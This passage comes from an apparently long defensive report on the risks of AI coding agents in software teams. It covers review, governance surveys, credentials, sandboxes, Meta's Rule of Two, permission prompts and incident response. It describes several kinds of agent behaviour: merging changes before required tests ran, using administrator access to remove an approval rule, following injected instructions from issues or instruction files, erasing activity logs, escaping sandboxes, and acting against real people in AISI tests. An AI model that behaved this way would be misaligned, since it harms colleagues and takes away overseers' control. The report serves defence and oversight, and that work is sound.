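The evidence for keeping changes small is older and broader. Agarwal and colleagues cite research linking the size and spread of a change to how many defects reviewers find. Agents make it harder to keep changes small. In Barrak and colleagues' data, agents' pull requests were about four times as large as people's. Splitting the work helps only if someone also checks the combined result. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved a set of eight linked pull requests within ten minutes. An agent then merged seven of them into one another in 58 seconds, six before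 the required tests had started. The combined change covered 56 files. It got a new approval and a passing test before it reached the main branch, but the record can't show whether the engineer read it as a whole.

Labeling a contribution as agent-authored seems to change how people treat it. *Merged, Not Measured* describes an agent's pull request that deleted two lines of code and never got approval. Four weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion, got approval in seven minutes and merged it after 14. This may reflect distrust of agents, or that a person was there to ask for a review. A team that treats labeled work more strictly gives its developers a reason to remove the label.

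Independent approval has the clearest rationale of these practices, but the quality of the approval matters as much as the rule. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One reran a new test that had passed in the pipeline, and it failed three times out of five. The same engineer approved two other changes on condition that someone fix a problem first, but both were merged without the fix because GitHub counts a conditional approval as an approval.

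Another rule requires the latest push to a pull request to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. This guards against a compromised session adding code at the last moment.

### Can review keep up?

Monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub figures that Chen and colleagues cite. According to a company report that Manji cites, Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day, and its engineers review the intention behind a change instead of reading every line.

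In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue that the volume of agent-written code is overwhelming human oversight. In leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. They propose that independent auditors ask developers to explain selected work without AI help, and that development stop on any work the developers can't explain. Each agent-written change may also take slightly more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

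In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of reviewers and proposes replacing human approval with automatic approval based on tests, security scans and an AI agent's reasoning, except where a named person must be legally accountable. Some evidence supports the proposal. AI reviewers don't get tired late in the day, and the 12 vulnerabilities PRGuard found in pull requests to widely used projects had not been publicly reported before.

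The fall in unreviewed agent changes to about 14% suggests that people in public projects still review agents' work, though it doesn't measure how carefully they read. Comments per line are also a weak measure of care, because a long mechanical change needs few comments.

Automatic approval is harder to justify for compromised agents than for ordinary mistakes, where Monperrus may well be right. Tests check that a program does what its developers intended, and a harmful line in AGENTS.md won't make any of them fail. The agent often writes the tests too. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents' commits more often used mocks, which stand in for real components and can let a test pass without running them. If the same model writes and reviews the code, one successful manipulation might affect both the writing and the review.

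Sorting changes by risk looks like the better compromise. Automatic checks can handle most changes, while people concentrate on the files, credentials and settings through which one session can affect everyone else. The sorting must be reliable, so it should depend on the files a change touches, not on the agent's description of the change. It would still miss a subtle flaw in an ordinary file, so reviewers should also sample changes to ordinary files.

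### What public repositories cannot tell us

Review at companies could be stricter or looser than in the projects these studies cover. Many public projects have a single maintainer, who has nobody else to ask for approval, whereas a company can require a second person to approve each change. But colleagues may trust one another more readily than public maintainers trust contributions from strangers. Colleagues also discuss changes in meetings and private chats, which the repository doesn't record.

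Researchers usually can't see a project's protection settings either. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) found an agent or bot recorded as the approver of only 54 merged pull requests, or 0.24%. In 33 of them, a person had finished reviewing before a bot merged the pull request. For the rest, researchers can't tell from the history whether the software merged on its own or a person had told it to merge once the tests passed. Such a count would miss approvals that an agent submits through a person's account, like the 71 at Bashi AI.

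Manji's study is unusual because it examines a private team, but it covers only three people and about two weeks of continuous enforcement, and Manji also directed the agents. The study was possible only because Manji's computer still held the session transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days. A company that wants to know who or what approved its changes would have to start saving those transcripts in advance.

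## Organizational rules on what agents may do

By the time a teammate reviews a change, the coding agent that made it has already read files and run commands with its user's access. A company can limit that access in advance by deciding who may use an agent, which agent they may use, and what the agent can reach.

### What companies say about their rules

The most relevant survey is Black Duck's *The State of AI-Powered Software Development*, because it covered coding tools in particular. The research firm UserEvidence surveyed 831 software engineers and operations staff for it in March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* reports that 97% used AI coding assistants, but only 30% said they fully governed them, and a quarter had no defined policy. According to Techzine's *AI code adoption is ubiquitous but governance lags far behind*, all respondents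 worked at organizations with at least 500 employees, and 52% were senior leaders, who know the policy but may not know which tools developers have installed.

Other surveys cover AI more broadly. Kiteworks' *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Policy Controls* cites a 2026 poll of 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* includes answers from executives, and Retool's *AI Governance Report 2026* surveyed senior technology and security leaders.

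| Survey | What the organization behind it sells | Some of its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Black Duck | Software security testing | 30% fully govern AI coding tools; 25% have no policy |
| ISACA, cited by Kiteworks | Training and certification | 38% have a comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025; 25% have none |
| Okta | Identity management | 92% of executives report widespread or moderate use of agents |
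| Retool | A platform for building internal software | 8% say they have strong governance; 55% want it in a central platform |

Two of the surveys found that about a quarter of organizations have no policy. Estimates of good governance range from 8% to 38%, probably because the surveys' questions and respondents differed. Vendors also tend to report a need for what they sell, and have little reason to report that customers are managing well. Retool, which sells a development platform, concludes that governance starts with the platform. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on an October 2025 survey, found a bottleneck in checking code. Sonar sells code-checking tools, though the bottleneck may well be real.

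Unapproved use is harder to measure, because developers may hide it and managers may not notice. In a company with no policy, it isn't clear which tools are unapproved. The effects on production, the live systems customers use, are also uncertain. Retool found that one in five organizations had had a production incident and that half couldn't say for certain whether they had. Many of these incidents may have been ordinary mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure attacks.

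### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

When an agent works through Ana's account, GitHub attributes its actions to her. Giving the agent its own account separates its actions from hers and lets the company cut off the agent without locking Ana out. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving every agent a distinct identity with its own keys.

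Giving an agent its own identity doesn't show who is directing it. In the guidance's example, an attacker approves payments through a company's purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't establish what its holder is authorized to do.

The separate account is useful mainly because it can have fewer permissions than Ana's. Ana may need to change the repository's protection settings, but her agent doesn't. Least privilege would have prevented the brief removal of the approval rule at Bashi AI, where agents worked through an administrator's account.

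Short-lived credentials, such as tokens that expire after an hour, limit how long a thief can use them. The token stolen from the maintainer of mantine-datatable, by contrast, still worked after almost five months. But an attacker who still controls the session can often get a new token, so expiry helps mainly after the team has ended the session.

A team can publish packages without storing a token that a compromised agent on a laptop could steal. It can use OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one online service confirm an identity to another. The team tells the package registry which repository and pipeline file may publish its package. When that pipeline runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of the job's origin. The registry checks the statement and returns a short-lived credential.

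If Cline had published this way and canceled its old tokens, the attacker would have had to publish through Cline's pipeline. That would have been harder than using a leftover token but still possible, since the malicious Red Hat packages were published from Red Hat's own pipeline with genuine short-lived credentials. A team therefore also has to control which changes can start the publishing job.

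### Sandboxes, central settings and approved plugins

A sandbox keeps an agent away from credentials and projects that its task doesn't require. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a robust sandbox for higher-risk uses. Where possible, the agency advises blocking all of the sandbox's network connections except those on an allowlist. It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox.

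Network limits make it harder to send stolen data out or download malware, but they can't stop every leak, because an agent that may push code to GitHub can also push a password there. Developers also commonly list secret files in a .gitignore file to keep them out of the repository. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, points out that an agent can still read those files from the disk.

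Centrally managed settings stop a hurried developer from turning these protections off. In Claude Code, administrators can lock the permission mode for the whole organization and add actions that the automatic check must always refuse. Anthropic reports that Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. But a tampered agent can ignore these settings, and they don't apply to a different agent that Ana installs privately.

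A list of approved plugins and MCP servers limits how outsiders can supply tools to the team. The joint guidance recommends listing versions as well as names, and after Plugin4Shell a team should also check that its agents verify the version they receive. Remote servers need a different check because their operators can change a tool after approval. OWASP recommends saving each tool's definition and comparing it with later versions. This catches a changed description, but a server could keep the description and change what the tool does.

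### Separating outside text from secrets

Cline's issue-sorting agent could both read strangers' text and run commands. In a safer design, an agent with no access to secrets or commands would read the issue and pick a label from a fixed list. An ordinary program would then apply the label and reject any other output. A stranger who manipulated the agent could only cause the issue to be mislabeled.

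The issue-sorting job must not share a writable cache with the publishing job (Cline's did), and the agent must not pass free text to another agent with more access. OWASP advises treating one agent's output as untrusted input to the next, because that output can carry an attacker's instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a general rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

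- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last property also covers harmful changes to shared code.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical coding agent inside a company. This agent needs both to access production systems and to change them, so it must avoid untrustworthy input. Meta suggests filtering everything the agent reads by author and having people review material that the filter wrongly blocks.

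Like the author filter in the GitInject experiments, this would probably stop a stranger's issue but not text that Ana's compromised agent writes in her name. A team could label everything agents write as untrustworthy, but Ben's agent could then read very little of a modern repository.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session if the change is one-way. Ana's agent could research a bug on the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connections before opening the company's code. This should prevent data theft, but the web text remains in the session and could still influence the code that Ben receives.

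Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule addresses only prompt injection, not ordinary mistakes, tampered software or intruders. Meta accepts that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user confirms a warning blindly.

### What official guidance adds

In the joint guidance it released on May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) tells organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what software companies already use coding agents for.

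Its more specific advice is easier to adopt. People should decide which actions need approval, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Agents also should not have write access to their activity logs, because a compromised agent could use it to erase the evidence.

The NCSC's advice is similar but still provisional. In May 2026, it recommended temporary credentials and the least access for the shortest time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It described its August advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow.

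The US standards agency NIST was at an earlier stage. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) described a possible project on agents' identities and permissions and invited comments until April, including on how to limit prompt injection. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, one proposed use case is software development and deployment, and a practical guide would follow if the project went ahead. NIST has also proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for multi-agent systems.

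OWASP recommends reviewing coding agents' instruction files as strictly as pipeline files, and requiring a developer's explicit approval before an agent edits its own instructions.

OWASP's list and the joint guidance offer expert judgment rather than measurements, so they are little help to a small team deciding what to do first. The GitInject experiments are more useful for that because they identified one setting that stopped three of nine attacks without preventing any useful work.

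### How much approval prompts help

A permission prompt lets an attentive person stop a manipulated agent before it runs a harmful command, but it doesn't protect against a tampered agent that skips the prompt or an intruder who approves the command.

In one experiment, only 13.6% of paid testers refused an obviously dangerous command. This is stronger evidence of carelessness than users' 97% approval rate for Claude Code's requests, because most of those requests are harmless.

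Many developers also avoid the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Skipping the prompts appeals partly because someone has to configure a sandbox, the safer option, for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

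Prompts look even weaker for a team. Suppose five developers' agents each propose the same dangerous command, and each developer independently has a 13.6% chance of refusing it. The chance that all five refuse is 0.136⁵, or about 1 in 21,000, but the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.864⁵, or about 52%. A team therefore can't rely on prompts to stop every agent from running the command, but prompts may help it detect the problem if whoever refuses tells the others.

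Users may pay more attention if agents ask fewer, larger questions. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about design rather than security, but they show that people read some requests.

Automatic checks avoid reviewer fatigue. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own modes, so some of the gap may come from differences in the users or their work. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, an improved version of the check still missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it, down from 12%.

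Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is sensible because such requests are rare enough for reviewers to read carefully.

### Prohibition, central control or discretion

A company can ban coding agents, manage them centrally, or let developers choose their own within technical limits. Any of these policies has to work in a team where some people use agents, others don't, and a few may use them secretly.

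A ban on coding agents is simple, and if everyone obeys it, nobody can manipulate an agent on a developer's machine. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that in March 2026 the NCSC considered the risks of AI-generated code "intolerable" for many organizations. That warning was mostly about unreliable code, but it supports caution where a failure would be ruinous. A ban makes most sense on a machine that signs releases, where an agent would save little time and could do enormous damage.

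For everyday programming, the result depends on how many people break the ban. In the earlier example of a team of twenty, colleagues faced a yearly risk of 2.0% if everyone used an agent with narrow reach. Secret users get no help from the company in limiting their agents, so this example assumes theirs have the broad reach described earlier. Three secret users would then create a risk of 1.8%, and four a risk of 2.4%. With these invented figures, a ban protects colleagues better than allowing everyone a narrow-reach agent only if at most three of the twenty ignore it. The company would also lose whatever the agents contribute.

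Central control means the company chooses the agents, versions, plugins and settings. When researchers report a flaw, the company can find out who is affected and update every copy. Ben benefits even if he never uses an agent, because he doesn't have to rely on Ana to follow security news. Black Duck's survey also found that 90% of teams with full governance reported a major efficiency gain, compared with 44% of the others. However, respondents were judging their own companies, and well-run companies may be better at both governance and efficiency.

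The main weakness of central control is that one bad choice affects everyone. It also misses agents the company doesn't know about, and inconvenient rules encourage people to use such agents or switch off safeguards. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, but the behavior it describes fits the figures on skipped prompts.

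Under the third policy, developers choose their tools and decide how closely to supervise them, while the repository, package registry and cloud accounts enforce the limits. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, Kai switches back to checking Claude's work before it goes out. Kai is right to treat work that affects other teams differently from private work, but a company can't assume that everyone will do the same.

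The best argument for this policy is that its limits also apply to unapproved agents. If Ana secretly installs one, it still can't merge code without Ben's approval or publish outside the pipeline, as long as Ana's own account can't either. The limits don't protect the other files and credentials on her laptop, so the company also needs to keep powerful credentials off it.

Letting developers use agents at their own discretion within limits seems best for a team where only some members use them, because it protects colleagues even if the company doesn't know who uses an agent. The company can still control plugins and versions centrally and ban agents from release and signing machines. This approach takes more work than an outright ban, and it fails if the limits exist only in a written policy.

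### Responding to one compromised session

If Ben notices that Ana's agent has changed a pipeline file unrelated to its task, the team should stop the session and disconnect the machine from the network. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, because commands it has started and sessions in the cloud can keep running. The NCSC says organizations should be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting off their communication with the model. Kiteworks, which sells data controls, reports that 60% of organizations can't terminate a misbehaving agent.

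A practiced response can be quick. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests were acting against real people and organizations. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovery and later cataloged 19 such actions, from 10 of 122 runs. AISI's security team was already watching for unusual data transfers, so an ordinary software team would probably take longer.

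At this point, the team should warn colleagues not to update their copies of the project, open Ana's branches or release new versions, even if it doesn't yet know what happened. With only a warning to "be careful", Ben wouldn't know whether he can run the tests. The team should also save the session's transcript and logs before anyone wipes the machine.

After isolating the machine, the team should revoke every credential the session could have read, including those it doesn't appear to have used. The NCSC's list includes keys, permissions granted to apps, and accounts that are still signed in. Isolation comes first because malware such as Miasma may react destructively when someone revokes a token. The team should then test that the old credentials no longer work, a step Cline missed.

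The search for changes should cover every branch, along with pull requests, approvals, comments, published packages, repository settings and cloud systems. This is much easier if the agent had its own account. Otherwise Ana has to separate her work from the agent's, partly from memory. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping so much AI-generated code they can't control* describes a GitLab survey in which 87% of respondents were confident that their teams could tell within 24 hours whether AI-generated code had contributed to a production incident. That confidence looks optimistic, since 43% reported difficulty distinguishing AI-written code from human code and 39% had systems that didn't track where code came from.

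A compromised session can leave changes that affect future sessions even after the team has reversed the obvious damage. Investigators should check instruction files, startup settings, plugin lists and the agent's saved memory, and remove any planted material from shared search indexes. Deleting pipeline caches is usually safer than inspecting them, since the pipeline can rebuild them from clean sources. The team should also look for later code that copied a flaw from the compromised session.

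Who else is in danger depends on how Ana's agent was compromised. If text manipulated the agent, the team must remove that text, or the next agent may read it and do the same thing. If someone tampered with the agent's software, every colleague with the same version has to stop using it. If an intruder was giving the agent instructions, replacing it won't help until the team has secured Ana's computer and accounts.

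### Why people should be able to report mistakes safely

All of this starts sooner if Ana reports the problem herself. She may be the only person who knows she approved a strange command or installed an unapproved plugin. If she expects to lose her job, she may delete the plugin and say nothing, while her stolen credentials continue to work.

Punishment would also fall mostly on people who were unlucky. Since 86% of the paid testers accepted a dangerous command, a company that disciplines Ana for accepting one is probably punishing her for something most of her colleagues would have done.

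A promise not to punish people for compromises can reduce total damage even if it makes them less careful. As an invented example, suppose a compromise does 1 unit of damage if someone reports it promptly and 5 if nobody does. If the promise leads people to report 60% of compromises, the average damage is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.6 units. If the threat of punishment reduces reporting to 30%, the average rises to 3.8, so the threat would have to prevent about 32% of compromises to keep total damage as low as under the promise. The promise would help less at a company where colleagues or monitoring software quickly discover most compromises.

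The joint guidance tells organizations to develop and test procedures for responding to a compromised agent, but it doesn't discuss how to treat the person who reports one. There seems to be no study of promises to users of coding agents about how they will be treated if they report, so the case for such promises relies more on reasoning about incentives than on direct evidence.

A useful promise would cover honest mistakes and the use of unapproved tools, but not deliberate harm or attempts to hide a known compromise. The company could still remove Ana's access while it investigates and require her to move to an approved agent. It should make the promise before anything goes wrong and apply it even to awkward cases, such as the Binance engineer who was interviewing for another job.
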